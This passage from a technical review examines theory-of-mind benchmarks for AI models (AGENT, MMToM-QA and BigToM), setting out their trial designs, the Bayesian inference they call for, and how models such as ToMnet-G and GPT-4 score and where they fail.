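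| Cost-reward trade-offs | The agent accepts some obstacles and refuses others | It goes to the object it accepted a higher cost for | It goes to the other object | Two: equal obstacles, or an easier one in front of the preferred object |

The trial types within a scenario are designed to detect shortcuts. In the action-efficiency scenario, for example, a model might learn that agents jump when a wall is in the scene and go straight otherwise. This rule works if the test clip removes the wall, but fails if the wall is still in view off to one side, where the agent has no reason to jump. To get both types right, the model has to work out whether the wall blocks the agent's path.

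In the first type of unobserved-constraint trial, the implausible clip reveals an empty floor. If every trial did this, a model could pass by rating any empty floor as implausible. So in the second type, both clips reveal an obstacle, but only one of the obstacles makes the agent's detour sensible.

### Measuring a preference in wall heights

The cost-reward scenario is based on a 2017 experiment by Liu and colleagues with ten-month-olds. One example trial has a blue object, a red object and walls of three heights. Each of its four familiarization clips shows the agent with one of the objects.

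| Object | Wall | What the agent does | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | medium | climbs it | blue is worth more than a medium climb |
| blue | high | gives up | blue is worth less than a high climb |
| red | low | climbs it | red is worth more than a low climb |
| red | medium | gives up | red is worth less than a medium climb |

Put together, the clips give an ordering:

cost(low) < reward(red) < cost(medium) < reward(blue) < cost(high)

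The agent has never chosen between blue and red, but the observer can now rank them by comparing the wall heights at which the agent gave up. Only these heights distinguish the two objects, since the agent reached each one once and gave up on each once.

In the test clip, both objects are present, and a rational agent picks the one with the higher utility, which is reward minus cost. Suppose that climbing a low wall costs 1 unit and climbing a medium wall costs 2, and that the blue object is worth 2.5 and the red one 1.5. If both objects are behind low walls, blue has a utility of 1.5 and red 0.5, so the agent should go to blue. If blue is behind a low wall and red is behind a medium one, the utilities are 1.5 and −0.5, which favors blue by a wider margin. In both cases, the implausible ending shows the agent going to red.

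Real agents are less consistent than this, so each climb is evidence rather than proof. Suppose each object is equally likely to be worth 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, and the agent climbs a wall of cost C for an object of reward R with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3(R − C))). After the four clips, there is a 73% probability that blue is worth more than red and a 5% probability that red is worth more. Otherwise, they are worth the same.

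As with the woman and the closed noodle shop, a refusal is evidence of what the agent wants only if the agent knows what is behind the wall. In AGENT, the agent always knows what is there.

### A hidden wall is not a false belief

In the unobserved-constraints scenario, the agent leaps on its way to an object, and a screen hides the middle of its path from the camera. An observer who expects efficient movement should conclude that there is a wall behind the screen. Csibra and colleagues (2003) found that infants draw this conclusion. This scenario looks closest to a test of beliefs because it involves missing information, but it is the observer who lacks the information, not the agent.

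If w stands for what is behind the screen and g for the agent's goal, the inference is

P(w | actions, g) ∝ P(actions | g, w) × P(w)

Suppose the probability of a wall is 0.5, and the agent leaps with probability 0.95 if there is a wall and 0.05 if there isn't. An observer who sees the agent leap can infer that the probability of a wall is now 0.95. This inference about the world works only because the formula has no separate term for the agent's belief. The agent acts on w itself, so it can't be wrong about w.

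AGENT has no false-belief trials, in which the observer must infer that an agent is mistaken. Unlike someone inferring a hidden obstacle from an agent's actions, the observer in such a trial already knows the fact that the agent is missing. In the Sally-Anne test, for example, the observer knows where the marble is and has to work out that Sally doesn't. A model of this inference must represent the agent's belief separately from the state of the world, and the interesting cases are those where the two differ.

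AGENT also cannot test whether a model can represent false beliefs. Consider an observer who allows a 10% chance that the agent is wrong about the wall. When the screen falls to show an empty floor, this observer can also explain the leap by supposing that the agent thought there was a wall. This raises the probability of the leap on an empty floor from 0.05 to 0.14. But the probability of the leap with a wall there is still 0.86, so the observer still finds the empty floor more surprising and gets the pair right, as does an observer with no notion of false belief.

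### BIPaCK: simulate, plan, compare

Shu and colleagues tested two models. One of them, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), belongs to the same family as the food-truck model and HBToM, and works on whole paths through a simulated physical scene.

BIPaCK first takes the positions and shapes of everything in the clip and rebuilds the scene in a physics engine. It then supposes a particular agent, described by the rewards it attaches to the objects and the weight it gives to effort. A planner computes the best path for such an agent, and BIPaCK compares this path with the one in the video:

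P(Γ | S, Θ) ∝ exp(−β D(Γ, Γ̂))

Γ is the path the agent took, S the scene, Θ the supposed rewards and effort weights, and Γ̂ the planned path. D is the distance between the two paths, and β sets how quickly the probability falls as they diverge. (In HBToM, β governed each single step. Here it applies to the path as a whole.)

Suppose the agent's path in familiarization lies at distance 1 from the path planned for an agent that prefers blue, and at distance 6 from the path planned for an agent that prefers red. With β = 0.5, the observed path is about 12 times (exp(2.5)) as likely if the agent prefers blue as if it prefers red. If the two preferences were equally probable beforehand, the probability that the agent prefers blue is now about 92%.

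For the test clip, BIPaCK plans a path for each supposed agent and averages the paths' distances from what the agent did, weighted by these probabilities. If the distances are again 1 and 6, the surprise is about 1.4 when the agent goes to blue and 5.6 when it goes to red.

### ToMnet and its graph version

The second model learns about agents from examples. It extends ToMnet, whose design BIB's baselines also followed. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) designed ToMnet to learn how to model agents without a built-in planner. ToMnet has three parts. A character net turns each of an agent's past episodes into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. A mental state net does something similar for the current episode so far. A prediction net uses both outputs to predict what the agent will do next.

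ToMnet is trained on many agents and learns what they have in common. Its fixed weights then act as a prior, and its summary of a new agent's past behaviour serves as evidence about that agent. In the simplest experiment, agents moved at random in an 11 × 11 grid, each with its own fixed probabilities of going up, down, left or right or staying put. After training on 1,000 such agents, ToMnet predicted the behaviour of new ones nearly as well as Bayes' rule allows.

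That success depended on the training population. A ToMnet trained on agents with one degree of randomness made worse predictions about agents with another, just as a Bayesian with the wrong prior would. Training on a mixture of populations helped. A natural test for any descendant of ToMnet is therefore how well it handles situations missing from its training.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also studied false beliefs, which AGENT doesn't test. They trained ToMnet on agents that could see only part of the grid, and it learned to predict actions based on false beliefs, including in a version of the Sally-Anne test.

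Shu and colleagues' version, ToMnet-G, represents each scene as a graph whose nodes are the agent, objects and obstacles. A graph neural network, which computes over the nodes and their connections, encodes the scene at each moment, and a recurrent network processes these encodings in order. The model pools its summaries of the familiarization clips, adds a summary of the test scene, and predicts how far and in what direction the agent will move next. It repeats this prediction until it has a whole path. The difference between that path and the real one is the model's measure of surprise.

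### What happened when trial types were missing from training

Shu and colleagues compared both models with adults who rated how surprising the endings were.

| Training | ToMnet-G (%) | BIPaCK (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All trial types | 90 | 96 |
| One trial type held out, then tested | 65 | 94 |
| One scenario held out, then tested | 71 | 94 |

The learned network's 90% in the first row is close to the human score of 91%. The other two rows suggest that much of that 90% came from patterns specific to the trial types in training.

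ToMnet-G does worse with one type missing than with a whole scenario missing, at least partly because it gets less training. To hold out a scenario, the researchers trained a model on the other three together, but to hold out a type, they trained it only on the remaining types in the same scenario, which for two of the scenarios leaves a single type.

The goal-preference trials show most clearly what ToMnet-G had learned. They come in four types, which differ in how hard the two objects are to reach.

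| Type | In familiarization | In the test clip | Does "avoid the harder obstacle" give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | equally hard | equally hard | no |
| 1.2 | equally hard | preferred object is easier | yes |
| 1.3 | preferred object is harder | equally hard | no |
| 1.4 | preferred object is harder | preferred object is easier | yes |

Even after training on the full training set, ToMnet-G did very well on types 1.2 and 1.4 and much worse on 1.1 and 1.3. In types 1.2 and 1.4, the agent can reach its preferred object with little effort and would have to overcome a harder obstacle to get the other one. A model can get these pairs right without using the familiarization, by predicting that agents take the easier option. In types 1.1 and 1.3, both objects take equal effort to reach, so only the familiarization shows which one the agent wants. ToMnet-G had correctly learned that agents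 avoid effort, but it relied on this instead of the agent's preference to make its predictions.

AGENT exposes this shortcut less clearly than it could have. None of the four types puts the preferred object behind the harder obstacle in the test clip, so the rule "avoid the harder obstacle" sometimes doesn't help, but it never gives the wrong answer. In BIB's preference task, by contrast, the shortcut leads to a score close to zero. A similar test would have been fair in types 1.3 and 1.4, where the agent has already taken the harder route to its preferred object once, so an observer could expect it to do so again.

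Gandhi and colleagues criticize AGENT's held-out tests as too easy because they differ only slightly from the training trials. The criticism is reasonable, and it makes ToMnet-G's result look worse, since small differences were enough to lower its accuracy to 65%. They also note that AGENT has no trials with multiple agents, inaccessible goals, tools or irrational agents, and they recommend testing new models on both AGENT and their own benchmark.

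### How much BIPaCK is given

BIPaCK, like HBToM, is open to the objection that it had the answers built in, in its case the true state of the scene, a physics engine and a planner. The objection is weaker for the true state than for the engine and planner, because ToMnet-G also starts from a scene graph. Neither model has to solve vision, so better perception can't explain the 29-point gap between them with one type held out. But because BIPaCK is given the true state, its results can't be compared with those of a model that works from pixels.

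BIPaCK uses the training clips only to calibrate its initial estimates of rewards and effort weights, not to learn its physics or planner. Holding out a scenario therefore removes very little that it relies on, and the drop from 96% to 94% is almost no evidence of how well it learns. AGENT's environment also contains a planner, which moves the agent to a chosen target, and *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* (2024) later used that planner to produce new training data. BIPaCK therefore explains the agent's behavior using a process similar to the one that generated it, in a similar simulated world. That may be why it agrees with the answer key more often than people do.

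As with HBToM, the result shows which knowledge is enough for the trials, but not whether designers must supply it. Shu and colleagues conclude only that a model must either acquire that knowledge or have it built in.

Learning the physics looks feasible. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes a model that learns by predicting an abstract summary of upcoming video frames. Its prediction error distinguished physically possible clips from impossible ones, though it had not been trained on data from the benchmarks. Such a model might replace BIPaCK's physics engine, but it would still need some way to represent goals and costs.

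A higher total error for the impossible clip also doesn't show that the error occurs where and when the violation does, as *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) points out. That paper marks the region and interval in which the violation becomes visible and compares errors only there. Its test covers physics, but the idea would suit AGENT. A rise in error when the agent turns toward the wrong object would be stronger evidence that a model has understood the preference than error that builds up elsewhere in the clip.

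### Later models

There appear to be no published scores on AGENT's surprise test for the video models of 2025 and 2026. The benchmark has mostly served as material for other projects, such as IntentBench. *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling* used AGENT to generate about 900 demonstrations of tasks such as "go to red object". *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* lists later models for infant-style tasks, all of which used BIB.

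The closest evidence on cost and reward comes from still images. In a task by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, an astronaut crosses colored terrain to pick up a care package, and the observer judges how costly each terrain is and how rewarding each package is. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) tested models of the time, including GPT-4V, on this task. The models' judgments were only weakly related to the average human judgment, and most had trouble even naming the background color.

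Newer models can do much better on related material. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) converted 258 cognitive science experiments into a common format and ran 50 models on them, all released between April 2024 and April 2026. The main score is R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's answers account for. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81 on an image experiment from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' 2020 paper on costs, rewards and action, while a new group of 30 people scored 0.80. This is one experiment, and its trials and scoring differ from AGENT's, but it suggests that current models can handle at least some problems of this kind.

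Video is harder for models than still images. Across all the video experiments, the best model's R² was 0.43, against a human reference of 0.92. On the subset with the most reliable human data, Gemini 3.1 Pro's R² was 0.23. Wu and colleagues suggest that the causes may be weak perception, the length of the input and the difficulty of tracking agents and objects over time. Physical reasoning was also Gemini's weakest topic in both images and video. This matters for AGENT because an observer who sees an agent climb towards a goal needs some idea of how hard the climb is to judge how much the agent wants the goal.

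Models that generate video have to produce the behavior that a mental state would lead to, rather than infer the mental state from behavior. *MindWorldBench* (2026) tests this and reports failures in carrying out the relevant actions and in tracking what a character would think if things were different. In *SVBench* (2025), generators act out social situations drawn from psychology experiments. One clip did not show the experiment it was meant to depict and earned only one of five points, for looking plausible.

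## Testing false beliefs and goals together: MMToM-QA

Agents in BIB and AGENT always know where their goal is. In MMToM-QA, a person searches an apartment for an object and may be wrong about where it is. Where she looks is evidence of both what she wants and where she thinks it is.

### Making the videos and the questions

Jin and colleagues made their videos in VirtualHome-Social, a household simulator that Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020) built for *Watch-And-Help*. In that test, an AI watches a person do a household task once, works out the person's goal, and then helps with the same task in a different home.

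Each apartment has a bedroom, kitchen, living room and bathroom, with an average of 26 objects and 16 containers and surfaces. A program picks an apartment, a goal and a starting arrangement, and a planner chooses the simulated person's actions. She assigns each object a probability of being in each place. She sees everything in her current room except the contents of closed containers, and updates her probabilities as she goes. The program therefore records what she wanted and believed at every step, which filming a real person could not provide. The benchmark has 134 of these videos, with an average of 36 actions each.

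Each of the 600 questions is about one moment in a video. The model gets the video up to that moment and a text that describes the apartment and lists the person's actions. The text gives the contents of closed containers, and the video shows what the person walks past and which way she is heading. One question is whether Emily has been trying to get a cupcake or a wine glass. The video shows her passing a wine glass on the kitchen table without picking it up, then heading for what could be either the cabinets or the microwave. Only the text shows that a cupcake is in the microwave.

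To write a question, the program needs one option that fits the person's behavior and one that doesn't. It finds them with what Jin and colleagues call an "ideal observer", which starts with all the possible pairs of goal and belief and eliminates some of them in two stages:

1. It knows what the person has seen, and removes any belief that contradicts this. If she has looked inside the oven and found only a salmon, she can't think there is a plate in it.
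2. It runs the person's own planner on each remaining pair, and removes the pair if the planned actions differ from what she did. (The researchers write that it removes pairs whose actions match, which must be a slip.)

The program then samples a question type and two opposing hypotheses that fit it, one that the ideal observer has ruled out and one that it has not, which becomes the correct answer. Unlike the ideal observer, a model taking the test has neither the planner nor the record of what the person saw.

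MMToM-QA also includes 1,000 training videos annotated with the person's goals and beliefs, but no practice questions. The researchers wanted models to learn how people behave, then use that knowledge to answer unfamiliar kinds of questions.

### Seven types of question

The 300 belief questions divide equally into three types, and the 300 goal questions into four.

| Type | What the person does | Question | Right answer |
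|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | Elizabeth has searched the oven and four cabinets and is about to open the fridge, which contains wine | If she wants wine, does she think there is some in the fridge? | yes |
| 1.2 False belief | Jennifer is about to open a cabinet, which contains no cupcake | If she wants a cupcake, does she think there is one in the cabinet? | yes |
| 1.3 Belief tracking | Charles has passed the fridge without opening it, searched two cabinets and gone on toward the dishwasher | If he wants salmon, does he think there is some in the fridge? | no |
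| 2.1 Goal given true belief | James has closed a fridge containing apples and is walking to a cabinet containing apples and wine | Does he want wine or an apple? | wine |
| 2.2 Goal given false belief | Mark is walking to a cabinet that contains a water glass | If he thinks there is no water glass in it, does he want a water glass or a cupcake? | a cupcake |
| 2.3 Goal given updated belief | Mary opens a cabinet containing chips and closes it again | Does she want chips or a condiment bottle? | a condiment bottle |
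| 2.4 Goal given future actions | William closes a cabinet containing a wine glass and walks toward another, in the direction of the dishwasher | Does he want a wine glass or a dish bowl? | a dish bowl |

Elizabeth's latest action is enough to answer the question about her. Someone who wants wine is more likely to open a fridge if she thinks there is wine in it. To answer the question about Charles, the observer has to consider his earlier actions. If he thought the salmon might be in the fridge, he would probably have checked when he passed it, or gone back after finding the cabinets empty. His walk past the fridge appears only in the video, since the text lists only the places he went to. But the fridge contains no salmon, so an observer who just reported its contents would also get this item right.

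*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) similarly distinguishes the types, saying that short-term belief questions depend heavily on world knowledge, which large language models already have from training, while longer-term questions depend on following how the situation changes. This account fits Elizabeth better than Jennifer, because the early models with the most world knowledge did very badly on short-term false beliefs.

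The decisive evidence that James wants wine is that he saw two apples in the fridge and left them there. His last walk doesn't help the observer choose between wine and an apple, because the cabinet he is walking to contains both. The observer therefore has to remember what James has seen and how he responded.

Mark probably wants the cupcake, because he would be unlikely to walk to the cabinet for a water glass if he thought there wasn't one in it. The cabinet has no cupcake, so if he expects to find one there, he is wrong about both objects.

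Jin and colleagues designed type 2.4 to test spatial reasoning, but in this item the observer doesn't need to imagine William's path. He is heading for the right side of the kitchen and may go on to search everything there, including the dishwasher. It contains both a dish bowl and a wine glass, so going there would suit either goal. The observer can instead infer that he wants the dish bowl because he has just closed a cabinet with a wine glass in it. The same kind of evidence settles James's and Mary's goals.

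### A false belief, step by step

Jennifer is in the living room, walking to a cabinet she is about to open. The cabinet contains a plate, chips, a water glass, a remote control, wine and a condiment bottle. The cupcakes are in the kitchen microwave. The question is whether Jennifer thinks there is a cupcake in the cabinet, supposing that she wants one.

Both options have the same goal, so the observer only has to compare the two beliefs:

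P(yes | walk, cupcake) / P(no | walk, cupcake) = [P(walk | cupcake, yes) / P(walk | cupcake, no)] × [P(yes | cupcake) / P(no | cupcake)]

Here "yes" means that Jennifer thinks there is a cupcake in the cabinet. Suppose she walks to the cabinet with probability 0.9 if she thinks so and 0.1 if she doesn't, and that the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand. The ratio is 9, so the probability that she thinks there is a cupcake in the cabinet is 90%. (If the cabinet had seemed an unlikely place to her from the start, the answer would be less clear.)

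This calculation doesn't use the cabinet's actual contents, because Jennifer can't see through the door. If the question were about wine, which is in the cabinet, the numbers would be the same and the item would belong to type 1.1. An observer who assumes that Jennifer's belief matches the actual contents gets the wine question right and the cupcake question wrong.

Jennifer mistakenly expects to find something in a place she hasn't checked. Nobody moves anything in the apartment without her knowledge, whereas Sally's belief was true until Anne moved the marble. MMToM-QA therefore tests whether a model can attribute a mistaken expectation to someone, but not whether it can track a belief that was once true and has become false.

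### An updated belief, step by step

Type 2.3 requires the observer to follow a belief as it changes. Before Mary reaches the first kitchen cabinet, she opens and closes four other cabinets and the dishwasher, none of which contains chips or a condiment bottle.

| What Mary does | If she wants chips | If she wants a condiment bottle | What the observer learns about her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the dishwasher and four cabinets | There were no chips, so she goes on | There was no condiment bottle, so she goes on | nothing |
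| Walks to the first cabinet | She may expect chips there | She may expect a condiment bottle there | nothing, if both expectations are equally likely |
| Opens it and sees the chips | She now knows where the chips are | She now knows the bottle isn't there | nothing yet |
| Closes it without taking anything | She has no reason to do this | She has to look elsewhere | she probably wants the condiment bottle |

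With the same probabilities as in the wine example, closing the door raises the probability that Mary wants the bottle from 50% to 95%.

An observer could easily reach the opposite conclusion. Mary went to the cabinet that held the chips, so someone who assumes she knew what was inside and ignores that she closed the door will infer that she wants chips. A model that only matches objects to the places she visited would also naturally choose the chips, because they are the only one of the two objects in the cabinet. To answer correctly, the observer has to distinguish what Mary believed when she opened the door from what she believed when she closed it.

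### How far the questions are joint

Of the 600 questions, 375 (all the belief questions and type 2.2) provide one mental state and ask for the other. The remaining 225 ask about the goal without providing a belief. With g for the goal and b for the belief, the three calculations are:

- Types 1.1 to 1.3: P(b | g, actions) ∝ P(actions | g, b) × P(b | g)
- Type 2.2: P(g | b, actions) ∝ P(actions | g, b) × P(g | b)
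- Types 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4: P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × Σ_b P(actions | g, b) × P(b | g)

The sum in the last line is over everything the person might believe. This is the only line where the observer has to consider different beliefs for each goal, as joint inference requires.

Even in these types, uncertainty about the belief often matters little. Mary has looked into the cabinet, so she certainly knows the chips are there, and James has seen the apples. The observer must track what each of them has seen, but doesn't have to weigh possible beliefs against each other to find the goal.

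Mark's item comes closest to the case of the woman and the noodle shop, where the right conclusion about what someone wants depends on what she believed. Without the information about his belief, his walk to a cabinet with a water glass in it could easily mean that he wants the glass. The question supplies the belief that makes this unlikely, so the model doesn't have to infer it. (Whether he expects a cupcake in the cabinet is still left open.)

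*UserHarness* (2026) treats an MMToM-QA item as a consistency check between belief, goal and action. This is a more modest description than joint inference, and it fits most of the questions well. A model needs to understand that a belief and a goal together produce an action, which is more than BIB or AGENT can test, but it rarely has to infer both. None of the questions asks for both, whereas participants in the food-truck experiment rated the student's desires and beliefs after the same clip.

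### How well people answer

Jin and colleagues recruited 180 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and tested them on 120 of the questions. Five people answered each question in each of three conditions. Their accuracy was 93.0% with the video and text together, 82.5% with only the text, and 68.9% with only the video. On every tested question, most participants chose the benchmark's correct answer.

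The table gives their scores by type, along with those of the two versions of GPT-4 in the original 2024 tests. GPT-4 received only the text, while GPT-4V, which also accepts images, received the text and video frames.

| Type (accuracy, %) | People: both | People: text | People: video | GPT-4: text | GPT-4V: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 95.8 | 96.0 | 69.1 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| 1.2 False belief | 96.7 | 95.8 | 64.3 | 12.0 | 13.0 |
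| 1.3 Belief tracking | 100 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 90.0 | 85.8 | 58.5 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 | 42.7 | 26.7 |
| 2.3 Goal, updated belief | 83.3 | 65.0 | 76.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 2.4 Goal, future actions | 88.9 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 42.7 | 52.0 |
| All | 93.0 | 82.5 | 68.9 | 48.0 | 44.0 |

People answered questions about short-term beliefs (types 1.1 and 1.2) about equally well with the text alone as with both text and video, so these 200 questions test reasoning about text more than combining text and video. On the other five types, people did clearly better with both inputs than with either one alone.

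People found type 2.3 hardest, especially when they had only the text. The text about Mary contains everything needed to answer, but a reader has to notice that the first cabinet Mary closes at the end is the one the text described much earlier as containing the chips. The text for a question averages about 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words), so some of the errors probably came from losing track of details rather than from misunderstanding Mary.

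### What scores far below chance mean

In 2024, GPT-4 got 48.0% of the MMToM-QA questions right with text alone, and GPT-J, a much smaller and older language model, got 50.7%. Both totals are roughly what guessing would produce. So are GPT-J's scores on the seven question types, which ranged from 38% to 56%, but GPT-4's ranged from 2.7% to 97%.

Someone who answers 100 questions by flipping a coin will usually score between 40% and 60%, and almost never 12%. GPT-4's 12% on false beliefs therefore suggests a consistent mistake, as does BC-MLP's low score on BIB's preference task. Reversing GPT-4's answers would have scored 88%. A score of 50% doesn't show whether a model is making a consistent mistake, because it could result from guessing, always choosing the same letter, or being right about one kind of item and wrong about another.

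The likely reason, which Jin and colleagues also give, is that GPT-4 answered from the true state of the apartment. This method gives the right answer in the true-belief questions, where the object is in the container, and the wrong answer in the false-belief questions, where it isn't. GPT-4's average over the two types is 54.5%, close to chance, even though it wasn't guessing on either. Li and colleagues' transformer showed the same split between true-belief and false-belief questions on the grid-world version of the task.

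Young children make a similar mistake. *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) describes how most three-year-olds answer a false-belief question with the object's real location instead of choosing at random. Psychologists call this reality bias and disagree about its cause. Some think young children don't yet distinguish beliefs from reality. Others think they do, but find reality so salient that they fail to set their own knowledge aside.

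One of the 2024 results gives uncertain support to the second explanation for GPT-4. SymbolicToM, an earlier method for improving theory of mind in language models, was used to give GPT-4 only the sentences that mention the relevant objects. GPT-4's score on false beliefs rose from 12% to 61%. But if the relevant object is a cupcake, this filter may remove the sentence that lists the cabinet's contents, since the list doesn't include a cupcake. GPT-4 would then not have seen the misleading fact, so the higher score wouldn't show that it had learned to disregard it. On type 2.3, where the misleading fact is that the container does hold one of the objects, the score with SymbolicToM was 0%.

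GPT-4 got 2 of the 75 type 2.3 questions right without help. Jin and colleagues suggest that it assumed the goal had to be one of the objects in the container the person opened. The score fits this explanation well, since that assumption leads to chips in Mary's case and to the wrong option whenever the other object isn't in the container. They did not test it directly, for example by changing what was in the container.

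Changing the prompt shifted GPT-4's errors between question types more than it reduced them. With two sample questions and answers in the prompt, its score rose from 42.7% to 100% on type 2.2 and from 12% to 39% on false beliefs, but it got none of the type 2.3 questions right. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, its score on type 2.2 fell to 5.3%.

A model can score very low because it fails to choose an answer, rather than because it makes a systematic mistake about minds. LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text, scored 3.8% overall when the prompt contained one sample question, because the prompt was too long for it and it often chose neither option. This problem can't explain GPT-4's 12% on false-belief questions, since GPT-4 scored 97% on true-belief questions, which have the same format.

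Adding video did not help GPT-4V, but the model saw only eight frames from each video, out of an average of about 1,900 per question. Those frames could easily leave out a person passing the fridge or closing a cabinet. Comparing GPT-4V with people who watched the whole clip is unfair on questions like Charles's, though it is fair on false beliefs, where the text alone was enough for people.

A more recent model, GPT-5.4, answers almost all the belief questions correctly but still struggles with goals when used on its own. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, report that it scored 98.0% on the belief questions and 49.7% on the goal questions. That goal average is close to chance, but it could again combine types far above 50% with types far below it. Other models in the same tests also had trouble with beliefs. The older GPT-4o scored 55.7% on the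 belief questions, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 71.7%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 1.3% on type 2.3.

### Videos of real people's choices

A planner controls the simulated person in the main test, so a model might do well by learning patterns in the planner's behavior. To check for this, Jin and colleagues made a second test set in which real people controlled the simulated person. Three participants who had never used the simulator searched two new apartments for objects the researchers assigned them. The resulting test set has 40 videos and 120 questions.

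| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4, text | GPT-4V, both |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (1.1) | 100 | 93.4 |
| False belief (1.2) | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Goal, updated belief (2.3) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| All types | 50.9 | 48.9 |

The pattern is similar but less extreme, and it is less certain because there are only 15 to 25 questions per type. GPT-4 got 6 of 19 false-belief questions right, and someone guessing would do that badly or worse about 8% of the time. It got 2 of 15 right on type 2.3, which would happen by guessing less than once in 200 attempts, so GPT-4 clearly still fails on this type when the behavior wasn't produced by a planner. BIP-ALM, the researchers' own system, scored 77.0% here and 76.7% on the main test.

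Three people are too few to show how widely human searches vary. The researchers used the same method to generate the questions, so the right answers may still depend on what the simulator's planner would have done. They also give no scores for people answering this set, so it is unclear whether real behavior is harder to interpret than the planner's.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that every video shows someone looking for an object at home. The person's goal is therefore always to find an object, and their beliefs are always about where objects are. The researchers want to add more varied situations and other aspects of mental life, such as emotions, desires and the constraints on what a person can do.

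The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that MMToM-QA also has only a single character and no higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what somebody else believes. Jennifer can be wrong about a cupcake, but nobody else is in the apartment to mislead her about it, help her find it, or wonder what she is looking for.

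## Adding stories, conversation and more than one agent

The people in MMToM-QA search alone and don't speak. Other benchmarks change things without a character's knowledge, let people talk, or put two or three of them in the same scene. Conversation adds a new kind of evidence, because a person can say what she believes or lie about it. Adding a second person also makes new goals possible, since one person can want another to succeed or fail.

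### BigToM: stories from a causal template

Kanishk Gandhi, who also led the work on BIB, later built a text benchmark called BigToM, presented in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023). Its stories follow a causal template, which lists the parts of a story and how they affect one another. In this template, what a character sees shapes what she believes, and her belief and desire together shape what she does. GPT-4 wrote one sentence for each part.

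In one story, a barista called Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Each part of the story is a separate sentence, so a program can add or omit a part and then attach a question about it. Some control stories replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. The benchmark has 25 versions of each of 200 stories, or 5,000 items.

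| Question | What the story reveals | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | whether Noor saw the swap | which milk she thinks is in the pitcher |
| Forward action | whether Noor saw the swap | what she will do next |
| Backward belief | what Noor does next | which milk she thinks is in the pitcher |

The Sally-Anne test is a forward question, since it reveals what Sally saw and asks what she will do. For a backward question, take Mei, a pearl diver who has spotted an oyster that she believes contains a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect it. The story doesn't mention whether she saw the octopus, so the observer has to work this out along with her belief:

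P(b | a, d) ∝ P(a | d, b) × Σₚ P(b | p) × P(p)

Here b is Mei's belief, a is her action, d is her desire for a pearl, and p is what she saw. Suppose she had a 50% chance of seeing the octopus, and would dive with a probability of 90% if she thought there was a pearl and 10% if she thought there wasn't. Her dive raises the probability that she missed the octopus, and so still thinks there is a pearl, from 50% to 90%.

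Backward questions come closest to joint inference in BigToM because the observer uses one action to infer both what Mei saw and what she believes. However, the story states her goal, so the observer doesn't have to infer it. What she saw also practically determines what she believes, which leaves only two explanations to choose between, and a model can answer by tracking her belief alone.

### Did GPT-4 use the action?

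Each backward question has a true-belief version, in which the character acts as if she knows about the change, and a false-belief version, in which she acts as if she doesn't. Gandhi and colleagues credited a model with understanding false beliefs only if it got both versions right. These are GPT-4's scores in 2023, without any sample questions in the prompt:

| Accuracy (%) | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
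|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Forward action | 98 | 81 | 79 |
| Backward belief | 86 | 53 | 40 |
| Backward belief, with the character's initial belief stated | 62 | 77 | 40 |

People scored 82% on the backward questions about true beliefs and 72% on those about false beliefs. Gandhi and colleagues think people found these questions hard because they could never be certain whether the character noticed the change. Most of the other models did far worse than chance.

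The last column of the table shows how GPT-4 failed. The two versions of each story have opposite correct answers, so a model that gets exactly one right has given the same answer to both. Based on the scores, GPT-4 did this in about 59% of the stories. In those stories, the character's action, the main evidence about what she believes, did not change its answer.

GPT-4's default answer depended on the wording. When the story left out the character's initial belief, GPT-4 gave the true state of the world in both versions 46% of the time and the outdated state in both 13% of the time. When the story stated the initial belief, these figures became 22% and 37%. Adding a worked example with its reasoning to the prompt raised the score on both versions to 58% without the initial belief and 65% with it. Gandhi and colleagues caution that a model can solve most items by copying the example's pattern.

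Recent results are harder to interpret because they usually combine all the questions. *AutoToM* (2025) reports 86.3% for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 82.4% for GPT-4o on BigToM. It is premature to conclude from these scores that the benchmark is "now saturated", as *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) does. If the three kinds of question had equal weight, a model could average 86% by answering every forward question correctly but only 59% of the backward ones.

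*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Luna scored 85.1% on 1,200 BigToM questions, half of them controls. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 86.9% on the same questions. Since the much older model scored slightly higher, the total probably doesn't measure the difficult part of the benchmark. Chung and colleagues also had to drop 50 further items because the stories left out an event that the correct answer depended on.

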